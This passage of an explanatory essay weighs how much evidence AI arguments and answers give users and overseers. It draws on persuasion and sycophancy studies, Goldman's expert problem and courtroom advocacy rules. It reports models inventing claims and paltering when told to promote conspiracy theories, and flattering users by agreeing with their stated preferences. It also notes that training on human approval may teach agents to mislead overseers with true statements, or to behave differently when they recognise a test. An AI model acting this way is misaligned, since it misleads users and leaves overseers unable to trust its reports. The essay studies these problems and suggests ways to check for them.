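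Very large changes were more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when GPT-4o argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. A change of that size therefore favoured the side the AI had argued for by a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The average changes were similar because arguing for a theory produced more small changes. The researchers looked for this difference only after seeing the data, but they found it again in the fourth experiment.

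Truth may not explain the larger changes, though. Nearly every theory was false, so arguing for the truth almost always meant arguing against a conspiracy. People may find it easier to give up a conspiracy theory entirely than to become certain of one, whether or not it is true. Researchers could test this with real conspiracies, such as tobacco companies' efforts to hide evidence that smoking kills.

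The difference was clearer in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to publish it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by no more than 8.8 points with any of the four models.

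Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about spreading claims that may be false, partly because doing so can damage their reputation. If so, asking "Would I post this under my own name?" might be a slightly better test of an argument than asking whether it feels convincing. But the posts were imaginary, and the researchers didn't test whether asking the question makes people's private beliefs more accurate.

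### Misleading people with accurate claims

The third experiment repeated the second, except that GPT-4o was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points, about as much as in the second experiment, but raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9.

This happened partly because GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it started presenting accurate information instead and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as effective as before, which implies that belief rose by nearly 8 points. Of the roughly seven points lost overall, therefore, about four came from weaker arguments and three from conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory.

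Most of what remained appears to be paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Only 5.9% of the claims GPT-4o used to promote the theories were clearly false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment. According to Costello and colleagues, it could still emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context and combine true claims in ways that implied something false. Even without the instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o hadn't relied heavily on false claims to persuade people. In the most accurate quarter of the second experiment's conversations, it raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as in the experiment as a whole.

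The instruction made GPT-4o less persuasive for false conclusions, but also made the false side harder to detect by checking facts. The table shows the estimated probability that a reader who perfectly checks five randomly chosen claims finds no clear errors. The estimates use the error rates from the two experiments and treat each claim as an independent draw.

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Clearly false claims when arguing for the theory | Clearly false claims when arguing against it | Chance of no errors in five when arguing for it | Chance of no errors in five when arguing against it | Likelihood ratio for the side arguing against |
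|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | 22.8% | 4.5% | 27% | 79% | 2.9 |
| Must be accurate | 5.9% | 4.0% | 74% | 82% | 1.1 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, passing the check was moderately good evidence that it was arguing against the theory, and so for the truth. Passing was weaker evidence when GPT-4o had to be accurate, because arguments on both sides usually passed.

GPT-4o misled people in these experiments because researchers told it to argue for conspiracy theories, but ordinary training may encourage paltering (misleading people with true statements) without any such instruction. Developers often train models on human feedback, rewarding answers that people rate highly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how different kinds of misleading statement affected people's decisions in a simulated marketplace with an AI assistant. Before this training, paltering and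 unverified claims were about equally harmful. After it, the estimated harm from paltering was nearly twice as high, up from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale, making it the most harmful technique measured.

This is a particular problem for an overseer. If the bank's engineer rewards an AI agent for explanations that look good and rejects any that contain a false statement, the agent may learn to write explanations that are accurate but misleading. For example, "All 400 tests pass" could be true even if none of the tests covers the part of the payment software the agent changed.

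### Differences between models

Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models at the time. As in the first two experiments, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told them to argue for a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Clearly false claims |
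|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21% | 3.6% |

When told to argue against the theories, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude and Grok were therefore slightly more persuasive when arguing for the false conclusion, and Gemini when arguing for the true one. Claude raised belief in the theories the most, although it made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini. This may be a coincidence, since there were only three models, but it fits the earlier evidence that false claims aren't what makes an AI system persuasive.

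All three had larger effects than GPT-4o in the earlier experiments. They may be better persuaders, or they may have benefited from writing more. The four newer models wrote an average of about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as the standard GPT-4o.

Unlike the other three models, GPT-5.2 usually did not promote a theory when instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations and refused in 15.6%. Its users ended up with more accurate beliefs because of how the model responded to the instruction, not because they could recognise a bad argument. A user who learned to trust GPT-5.2's arguments could easily be misled after switching to one of the other models. The experiment also used only one set of instructions, and GPT-5.2 might have been more willing to promote the theories with different wording.

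People couldn't identify the misleading AI by how good it seemed. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one (4.11 versus 3.84 on a 1-to-5 scale). When it promoted a theory, they also found it more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more. They considered it about equally unbiased in both roles. The second experiment had similar results, but the difference in trust was too small to rule out chance.

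In their combined analysis of all four experiments, Costello and colleagues report that people rated the AI that argued against the theories more highly. This conflicts with their abstract, their discussion and the first two experiments. The difference in trust is 0.09 standard deviations, the same size as in each of the first two experiments but in the opposite direction. The researchers may have accidentally reversed the labels. If they didn't, the newer models or the instruction to be accurate must have changed which AI people preferred. Either way, the differences are too small for people to rely on their impression of an AI system when deciding whether it is right.

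### Correcting the false beliefs

After the AI had argued for a theory, participants read a notice that it might have used false information. They then had a second conversation with GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less confident in the theory than when they started. In the second experiment, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it began. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemtrails dropped to 10%.

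This could just mean that people believe whichever AI they talked to last. The fourth experiment provides some evidence against that explanation. People the AI had argued into believing a theory again lost that belief after a second conversation to correct any false claims, but people it had argued out of a theory didn't return to believing it after the same kind of conversation. The truth seems to have had an advantage once a second system checked what the first had written.

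However, the corrections took place under favourable conditions. Participants had just learned that the AI might have misled them, a warning chatbot users don't normally get, and the second system had been given the first system's instructions. Rebutting false claims is also less useful against paltering, which misleads through a selection of accurate facts, because the checking system has to identify what is missing.

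### From the experiments to everyday use

These experiments give no general likelihood ratio for AI arguments. Liu and colleagues collected their main data in February 2025 and instructed Claude to write short, casual messages. Claude wrote only about 70 words per question, so it had little opportunity to overwhelm anyone with facts. A newer model writing at length might be much more persuasive, and the experiment can't show whether it would be equally persuasive for right and wrong answers.

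Participants also had little time to think or check claims. Liu and colleagues gave them at most three minutes per question, and the median conversation in Costello and colleagues' experiments lasted between five and ten minutes. A user with more time and a search engine could catch many invented facts, which should increase the truth advantage. Paltering would be harder to catch, for the reasons above.

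It is also unclear whether true beliefs last longer than false ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Liu and colleagues didn't follow up with their participants. Before participants left, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory, so they couldn't observe how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

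Researchers assigned the sides at random, which is the most important difference from everyday use. When people ask a chatbot a question, it may argue for the right answer much more than half the time.

Liu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often it would need to. If Claude argues for the right answer in a fraction *p* of conversations, and people respond as they did in the quiz, their accuracy changes by

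12.2*p* − 15.1(1 − *p*) percentage points

This is zero when *p* is about 0.55, so on these figures talking to Claude would make people more accurate if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time, and less accurate if it did so less often. For DeepSeek v3, the threshold would be about 68%. A chatbot that is no more persuasive for true conclusions than for false ones can therefore still improve its users' beliefs if it usually argues for the right side.

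## What the system's own choice of conclusion and its record add

In the experiments above, researchers told the AI systems which side to take. When a user asks an open question, the system chooses the answer, and that choice is testimony. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of yes-or-no questions about traffic policy correctly, both when the right answer is yes and when it is no. Its "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 5, or 19. If it could have written an equally convincing case for "no", the reasons it gives have a ratio of about 1 for a reader who can't check them. If that reader starts at 50%, they should move to 95% after seeing the "yes" and stay there after reading the reasons.

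The hard part is finding out whether the 95% figure is right and whether it holds for the question at hand.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

The problem is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little to judge the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

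- the experts' arguments for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Novices can't check most of what an expert's argument relies on, but Goldman thinks they can still learn something from how a dispute goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest expertise, although Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without it. A fluent AI system's replies provide little of this evidence, because the system has a smooth reply to nearly everything, whichever side it is on.

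Agreement is worth less than it seems when the experts aren't independent. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. If expert X believes a claim and expert Y then agrees, Y's agreement multiplies the ratio by

P(Y agrees if X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees if X believes it and it is false)

A guru's blind follower always agrees, whether the guru is right or wrong. The probability of agreement if the guru is right, divided by the probability if the guru is wrong, is therefore 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, as long as it is 40% whether the guru is right or wrong.

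If two AI models are each right 90% of the time, one model's answer has a likelihood ratio of 9. Two matching answers would have a ratio of 81 if the models' errors were independent. But models often learn from similar text, which can lead them to make the same errors. If the second model agrees 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement has a ratio of only 1.6, and the two answers together have a ratio of about 14. Asking the same model again usually adds even less.

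Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since they show that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. An AI model's nearest equivalent is its score on standard tests, but that score is a track record on the test's questions, which may not resemble the user's.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A user can likewise ask who built a chatbot and what they rewarded it for. If several companies train their models on users' approval, consulting a second company's model won't remove the resulting bias. Goldman notes that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect.

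He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a novice who can't judge an expert's answers when they are given can easily check some of them later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see whether the mechanic's repair worked. When there were thousands of possible answers, repeated success is unlikely to be luck.

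*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doesn't share Goldman's limited optimism. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling a dispute between experts by studying the issue themselves, but doubts that the alternatives reliably leave them with a better justified judgement. One of those alternatives, checking a track record, is easier with AI systems. A user can test a chatbot on a hundred questions with known answers in an afternoon, which a juror can't do with an expert witness before a trial.

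### When the answer follows the user

A system's choice of answer is weaker evidence if it depends on what the user wants to hear. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested this by asking 106 models about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job, and allowing only yes or no answers. When asked "Is Luna the better choice?", the models said yes 48% of the time on average. When the question began "I've settled on Luna", they said yes 24 percentage points more often, and the increase appeared in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh tested both options in every decision, so the increase can't have come from one option being better than the other.

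These decisions had no right answer, but an invented example shows how such a shift would change the evidence. Suppose a model says yes to 70% of good plans and 20% of bad ones when a user asks neutrally. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and should raise the user's belief that the plan is good from 50% to 78%. If the user reveals a preference for the plan and both rates rise by 24 points, to 94% and 44%, the ratio falls to 2.1 and a yes should raise the user's belief only to 68%. A no becomes more informative, because the model now says no to only 6% of good plans but 56% of bad ones. It should lower the user's belief to about 10%, compared with 27% after a neutral question.

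Users can't apply this correction mechanically, since the direction of the bias depends on the wording. On average, the models agreed 41% of the time with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% of the time with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the sentence ended in "right?" and 14 points more often when it ended in "maybe?" Many newer models also agreed less often with "right?", but still agreed more often with "I've settled on Luna". Parikh concludes that the lower agreement is a response to a particular construction, since a model that consistently discounted users' preferences would have treated all these wordings alike.

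How often a system agrees with users also depends on the social setting. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model instructed to act like a casual friend agreed with users 93% of the time on a set of disputed topics, whichever of two opposing stances they took. Without those instructions, it agreed 5% of the time and usually declined to endorse either stance. If a system would agree with both a claim and its opposite, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

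A claim in the prompt can influence a chatbot's answer even if the user doesn't endorse it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) added assertions to factual questions, each supporting an answer the model would otherwise have rejected. Models often moved towards the asserted answer whether or not the question presented it as the user's own belief. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, the models gave the source's answer more often. Some of what looks like flattery may therefore be ordinary reliance on whatever the prompt contains. If a user pastes in a newspaper article and asks whether its main claim is true, the chatbot's yes may, like the blind follower's, repeat the article without adding evidence.

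Sycophancy can also affect which examples a system gives. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people play a guessing game with GPT-5.1. The players saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. They guessed in each of three rounds, and the AI showed them a new sequence between rounds. When the new sequences were random ones that followed the rule, 29.5% of players who gave a final answer found the rule. When GPT-5.1 behaved as it normally does, only 5.9% did. That was no better than when the researchers told it to choose sequences that confirmed the player's guess (8.4%), and players' confidence rose by a similar amount in those two conditions.

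Suppose a player guesses "numbers that go up by 2" and the AI shows 8-10-12. If the AI drew the sequence at random, and such a sequence is ten times as likely under the player's rule as under the real one, a player who was 50% confident in the guess should become 91% confident. But if the AI picked 8-10-12 to match the guess, it would have done so under either rule, and the player should stay at 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this result. If users state guesses in proportion to how much they believe them and take the matching examples at face value, their beliefs get no closer to the truth on average, while each user becomes more certain of the guess they stated. This happens even to unbiased users if they are unaware of how the AI chose its examples.

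### Choosing the side that will win

A system told to persuade someone has another reason to choose a side it wouldn't otherwise take. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested four models on questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers kept 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same when they reworded the question, and treated that answer as the model's belief.

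They then told each model to choose a side and convince a judge, whose description they had written to clash with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above revenge had to convince a vindictive judge who leaned towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when the researchers left out the description. So a model's choice of side may reveal little about its view when its goal is to persuade. This doesn't show that the models would misreport their view if someone simply asked for it, because agreeing with the judge is a sensible way to win. The bank's AI agent is in much the same position as these models if it knows that the engineer hopes to release the new software on Friday and its developers trained it to win approval.

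The models next argued for both sides of each question, sometimes alone and sometimes against each other. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged which side was right, and this time the researchers told it to be objective. All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Persuasiveness might therefore give a listener a clue to what the system would have said if asked neutrally.

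A less encouraging explanation is that Haiku may have preferred the sides it already agreed with. It chose the same side of a question in about 78% to 86% of its decisions, depending on the format, regardless of which model was arguing, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If models with similar training share many opinions, the sides Haiku agreed with would often have been the ones the other models believed too.

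Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without revealing which was which. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that it cited more evidence. Someone who used these qualities to guess what a model believed would have been wrong more often than right. All the judges in this study were AI models, so people might judge the arguments differently.

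### Whether people learn whom to trust

Users could protect themselves from unreliable systems if they learned from experience which ones to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether they do in four experiments. Jones and colleagues first had participants answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which defended an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the adviser was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

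The table shows how often the adviser changed people's minds in that fifth conversation. Participants who got feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
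| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The rates are lower in the third experiment because participants were harder to persuade on its fifth question. They had answered it correctly with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. In the first two experiments, they had been unsure about the fifth question.

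Without feedback, an adviser's record made no clear difference to whether people followed its advice. In the third experiment, the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of people out of a correct answer, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right. Chance could explain that gap, but there was no sign that people trusted the better adviser more. Participants in the second experiment estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer incorrect statements than the others, but they followed its advice no more often.

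Feedback helped, but people still relied too much on bad advisers. Suppose someone initially considers every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After an adviser gets four out of four answers wrong, they should expect the fifth to be right only one time in six. The fifth answer is then five times as likely to be wrong as right, so it is evidence for the opposite answer. In the first experiment, 61% of people still followed the adviser at that point.

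It is less clear that people trusted the good adviser too much. By the same calculation, four right answers out of four give its answer a likelihood ratio of 5. If a person is 95% sure of their own answer, the adviser's disagreement should lower their odds from 19 to 1 to 19 to 5, or 79%. That person should keep their answer, but 67% of participants with feedback gave theirs up. However, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who knew this would start at about 55% and fall to about 20% after the adviser disagreed, so giving way would be reasonable. The adviser was wrong this time, but participants couldn't have known that from its record.

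People trusted the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any record, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Across all conversations, 83% of participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 and 65% with the human advisers. A perfect record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped the human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers, who were ordinary participants and often knew little about the question, may have explained even correct answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations (one said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

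That weakness made the human advisers more informative. In the fifth conversation, they changed people's minds 65% of the time when arguing for a right answer and 33% of the time when arguing for a wrong one, a ratio of about 2. GPT-5 did so 78% and 63% of the time, a ratio of 1.2, and the difference between its two rates could be due to chance. The human advisers were worst at defending false answers that they had rejected earlier, succeeding only 26% of the time. If people find it hard to argue for what they think is false, their persuasiveness gives listeners evidence that a chatbot's may not.

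Across all four experiments combined, AI advisers persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with them when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing against it. These figures exclude conversations in which the adviser's record could have affected the result. The advantage of arguing for the truth was about 1 percentage point for someone 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for someone 90% sure. This advantage also seemed to require conversation. In the third experiment, some people got only a one-line hint naming an answer, and true hints were no more persuasive than false ones.

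The clearest sign that an answer was false was that the AI adviser gave up arguing for it. Advisers abandoned their assigned answer in 8% of conversations when it was false, but in only 1 of 1,467 when it was true, so a listener who saw this happen could be almost certain that the answer was false. But every case involved GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 gave up most often.

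The experiments may overstate how poorly people learn, since participants earned nothing for accuracy and had only five short conversations. But chatbot users often don't find out which answers were wrong. Even participants who did find out couldn't tell why the adviser had misled them. Those with the always-wrong adviser in the first experiment thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes or been instructed to mislead them. The difference matters for predicting what the adviser will do next, because honest mistakes tend to occur on hard questions, while a system with its own goals may be wrong wherever those goals are at stake.

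### How far a record carries over

A record consists of questions whose answers someone has checked, and people most need advice on questions nobody has checked. Suppose again that a source is right 95% of the time on checked yes-or-no questions. Let *m* be the chance that, on the new kind of question, its answer is unrelated to the truth, so that it is right only half the time. The likelihood ratio of its answer is

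(0.95(1 − *m*) + 0.5*m*) ÷ (0.05(1 − *m*) + 0.5*m*)

With *m* at 0.2, this is 0.86 ÷ 0.14, or 6.1. The table shows how the ratio changes for sources with different records.

| Chance that the record doesn't carry over (*m*) | Right 95% of the time | Right 99% of the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 99 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 13 | 28 | 39 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3 |

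If there is a 20% chance that the record doesn't apply to a new kind of question, even a perfect record gives a ratio of only 9, which takes a user from 50% to 90%. Checking a few questions of the new kind might raise that limit, but checking another thousand of the old kind won't.

If the source says what the user hopes to hear whenever its answer is unrelated to the truth, its agreement is weaker evidence, with a ratio of 4 instead of 6.1 when *m* is 0.2 and its record is 95%. Its disagreement has a ratio of 19, because it disagrees only when it is actually answering the question. If the source instead deliberately gives wrong answers on the new kind of question, its answer has a ratio of 3.2 when *m* is 0.2. When *m* is 0.5 the ratio is 0.9, so the answer is weak evidence against what the source says.

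Overseers can also misread a record by using the agent's accuracy to decide how much to update. If the bank's agent called all its earlier changes safe and 95% of them were, it was right 95% of the time, but its word still has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it called the unsafe changes safe too. The 95% belongs in the engineer's prior odds that a change is safe. To learn how much to update on the agent's word, the engineer needs to know how often it calls unsafe changes safe.

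The engineer could find out by giving the agent a mixture of sound changes and changes with planted flaws, without saying which are which. If it approves 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones, its approval has a ratio of 19 for changes like these. The test should resemble the real work as closely as possible, to keep *m* low and because an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. The engineer would also learn more by having the agent review its own changes than a colleague's, since it may have a reason to approve its own.

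### Counting a source once

When a chatbot answers "yes" and then explains why, the answer may add no evidence beyond the explanation. Suppose it says yes only because a well-run study found that traffic fell, and that such a finding has a ratio of 6. The user hears the answer, looks up the study and confirms the result. The total ratio is still 6, which takes the user from 50% to 86%. Treating the answer and the study as separate evidence would count the same study twice, giving a ratio of 36 and a belief of 97%.

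Goldman's fraction for a second expert also applies when the second expert is replaced by the chatbot's argument. If the chatbot can defend any answer it gives, its argument, like the blind follower's agreement, adds no support for the answer until the user checks something. Checking can also reduce the value of the chatbot's testimony. If the study turns out not to exist, the user loses a reason for the claim and has to wonder where the answer came from. Courts separate testimony from argument by forbidding lawyers to vouch for their client's cause, a rule described in the next section.

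To get useful testimony, a user should ask "Do congestion charges permanently reduce traffic?" without hinting at a preferred answer. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Don't Tell* that models are least sycophantic when users ask questions, more sycophantic when they make statements, and most sycophantic when they express conviction. Turning a statement into a question therefore helps, but the models in Parikh's study still gave in when a question began by stating the user's preference.

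Telling a model not to flatter the user is less reliable than hiding which side the user is on. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the instruction "Don't be sycophantic" on disputes in which one of the parties was the user. The instruction made little difference to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which still strongly favoured the user, but it made GPT-4.1 favour the other party. A user can avoid this by describing the dispute as one between two strangers, so that the model can't tell which party is the user.

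The user can also open a new chat and ask the opposite question, such as "Do congestion charges fail to reduce traffic in the long run?" If the chatbot says yes to both questions, the wording decided at least one of the answers, and the user should give neither much weight. Consistent answers rule out that problem, but they come from one source, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Asking for the best case on each side brings out facts that a one-sided answer would omit, but the user can't learn from either case which answer the chatbot would have chosen. Someone who reads two equally good cases and settles on 50% may be ignoring a neutral answer with a likelihood ratio of 6. It is better to ask the neutral question first, in its own chat, and then request the two cases in another.

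## How courts use advocates who will argue either side

A trial lawyer may prosecute a burglar one week and defend one the next. The fact that this lawyer is arguing for a defendant's innocence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, as does a chatbot's support for whichever side a user assigns it. Courts have dealt with such advocates for centuries. They let lawyers argue but don't treat what lawyers say as testimony.

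Judges in US federal criminal trials in nine western states can tell jurors, "Questions, statements, objections, and arguments by the lawyers are not evidence." The sentence comes from the Ninth Circuit's model instruction *6.7 What is Not Evidence*. Jurors may use a lawyer's closing argument to help them interpret the evidence, but if they remember the facts differently from the lawyer, they should go by their own memory. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for civil trials, *1.10 What is Not Evidence*, is almost the same.

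Suppose a lawyer argues that a driver should have stopped because the traffic light was red. The jurors can judge for themselves whether a driver should stop at a red light, but they need a witness or a photograph to tell them whether the light was red.

A general warning is unlikely to be enough when a lawyer has said something improper that needs prompt correction, according to the commentary in the Ninth Circuit's *1.4 What is Not Evidence*. The judge should then correct the lawyer immediately and identify the statement. The standing notice on many chatbots that they can make mistakes is the same kind of general warning.

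### Rules for advocates

Every US state bases its rules of conduct for lawyers at least partly on the model rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Under Rule 3.4(e), in the ABA's *Fairness to Opposing Party & Counsel* (2022), a lawyer at trial may not give a personal opinion on whether a defendant is guilty, a witness is credible or a cause is just. The lawyer also may not claim personal knowledge of disputed facts, except when testifying as a witness.

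This rule prevents lawyers from adding testimony to their arguments. If lawyers could vouch for their clients, jurors would be suspicious of any lawyer who didn't. Every lawyer would then have to vouch for every client, so the vouching would be worthless as evidence, though it might still sway jurors who took it at face value. Chatbots have no such rule. If a user tells a chatbot to defend a congestion charge, it can add that it finds the evidence overwhelming.

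Lawyers also owe the court some honesty. Rule 3.3, which Nebraska has adopted as *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* (Nebraska Judicial Branch), bars them from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law, or offering evidence they know to be false. They must also tell the judge about any binding legal authority that directly contradicts their case if the other side has missed it. But they don't have to be even-handed. According to the commentary that the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes with the rule, a lawyer need not give a "disinterested exposition of the law".

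A lawyer's duty to volunteer unfavourable information mostly covers law rather than facts. In a civil case, a lawyer can usually leave out a witness who would hurt the client, and can therefore mislead with true statements. Courts rely on the other side to find that witness, and they help by making each party hand over relevant documents on request. In American criminal cases, prosecutors must also disclose important evidence that favours the defendant.

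The rules change when the other side is absent, for instance when a lawyer asks for an urgent order to freeze someone's bank account before that person can move the money. Rule 3.3(d) then requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts they know, including those that hurt their case. A chatbot user who asks for one side of an argument is in the same position as that judge, but no such rule requires the chatbot to disclose the facts against that side.

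### What carries weight instead

Jurors must base their verdict on exhibits and testimony. Witnesses swear to tell the truth, can go to prison for lying, and have to answer the opposing lawyer's questions. Suppose that without cross-examination, jurors would believe 80% of truthful witnesses and 60% of lying ones. The fact that jurors believed a witness would then be weak evidence that the witness was truthful, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. If cross-examination discredits half of the liars and a tenth of the truthful witnesses whom jurors would have believed, they will believe 72% of truthful witnesses and 30% of lying ones, which raises the ratio to 2.4.

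Penalties can also make a party's decision to testify informative. Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* models a dispute in which each party can misrepresent the evidence in its own favour at a cost. In equilibrium, a party testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, neither testifies when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected, and they never both testify. If arguing cost nothing, a party would argue whatever the evidence was, so its decision to argue would not be informative.

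### The case for partisan advocates

Many countries, including France and Germany, give judges a larger part in gathering evidence. Lawyers call systems that rely on a neutral investigator inquisitorial and those that rely on opposing parties adversarial. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defended the adversarial system by arguing that a person who investigates alone tends to recognise a familiar pattern early, settle on an explanation and then fit the remaining facts to it. He thought opposing advocates counter this by keeping the judge undecided until both sides have made their strongest case.

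Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that it can be cheaper to motivate two partisans than one neutral investigator. Suppose a court wants someone to look for evidence on both sides of a dispute. Each search takes £1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If evidence turns up for only one side, that side wins. If it turns up for both or neither, the judge orders a compromise. The court can see the outcome but not the effort, so it has to base pay on the outcome.

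The court offers a neutral investigator a bonus for a clear winner, because a bonus for a compromise would reward an investigator who did nothing. Searching on one side produces a clear winner 40% of the time. Searching on both sides raises this only to 48%, because the findings sometimes cancel out. The second search takes £1,000 worth of effort and adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a clear winner, so the bonus must be at least £12,500 to make that search worthwhile.

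Now suppose the court hires two advocates and pays each a bonus for winning. An advocate can win only by searching and finding evidence when the opponent finds none, which happens 24% of the time if both search, so a bonus of £4,167 is enough to make searching worthwhile. The court pays £2,000 per case on average, compared with £6,000 for the neutral investigator. If each search succeeded more than half the time, searching the second side would make a clear winner less likely, so no bonus of this kind would get a neutral investigator to search both sides.

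This argument is weaker for AI systems, because a developer who logs every search can often see whether a system looked for evidence on both sides. It is stronger when developers reward a system only for the final decision.

### Learning the truth from partisan evidence

The judge still has to interpret what the two sides present. The economist Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that a judge can learn something even when neither side produces evidence. Suppose the plaintiff has an 80% chance of having proof if a claim is true, the defendant has a 40% chance of having disproof if it is false, and neither can forge evidence. Silence from both sides is then one third as likely if the claim is true (20%) as if it is false (60%), so it lowers the judge's belief in the claim from 50% to 25%. The judge should therefore rule against the plaintiff, which places the burden of proof on the party more likely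 to have the evidence.

The judge is then wrong only when the claim is true and the plaintiff can't prove it, which is 10% of all cases. A neutral investigator who found the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, would leave the judge guessing in the other 40% of cases and wrong in half of those, or 20% of all cases. But the judge can get the lower error rate only by knowing which party is better informed, and a chatbot user often can't tell what a chatbot would have found.

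In a 1996 model by Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi, even a naive jury, one that makes no allowance for selection, can reach the right answer. Gathering evidence in the model is like flipping a coin. The plaintiff reports only heads, the defendant reports only tails, and damages are proportional to the share of heads the jury sees. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and each side pays for 100 flips. The plaintiff then reports about 70 heads and the defendant about 30 tails, so a jury that counts them gets the correct share, 70%. Both samples are biased, but the side with the facts in its favour finds useful evidence more cheaply.

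The same mechanism can correct for a prejudiced jury. If the jury leans towards the plaintiff by the equivalent of 20 heads, the plaintiff gains less from each further flip and stops after finding 50 heads. The total is still 70 heads and 30 tails.

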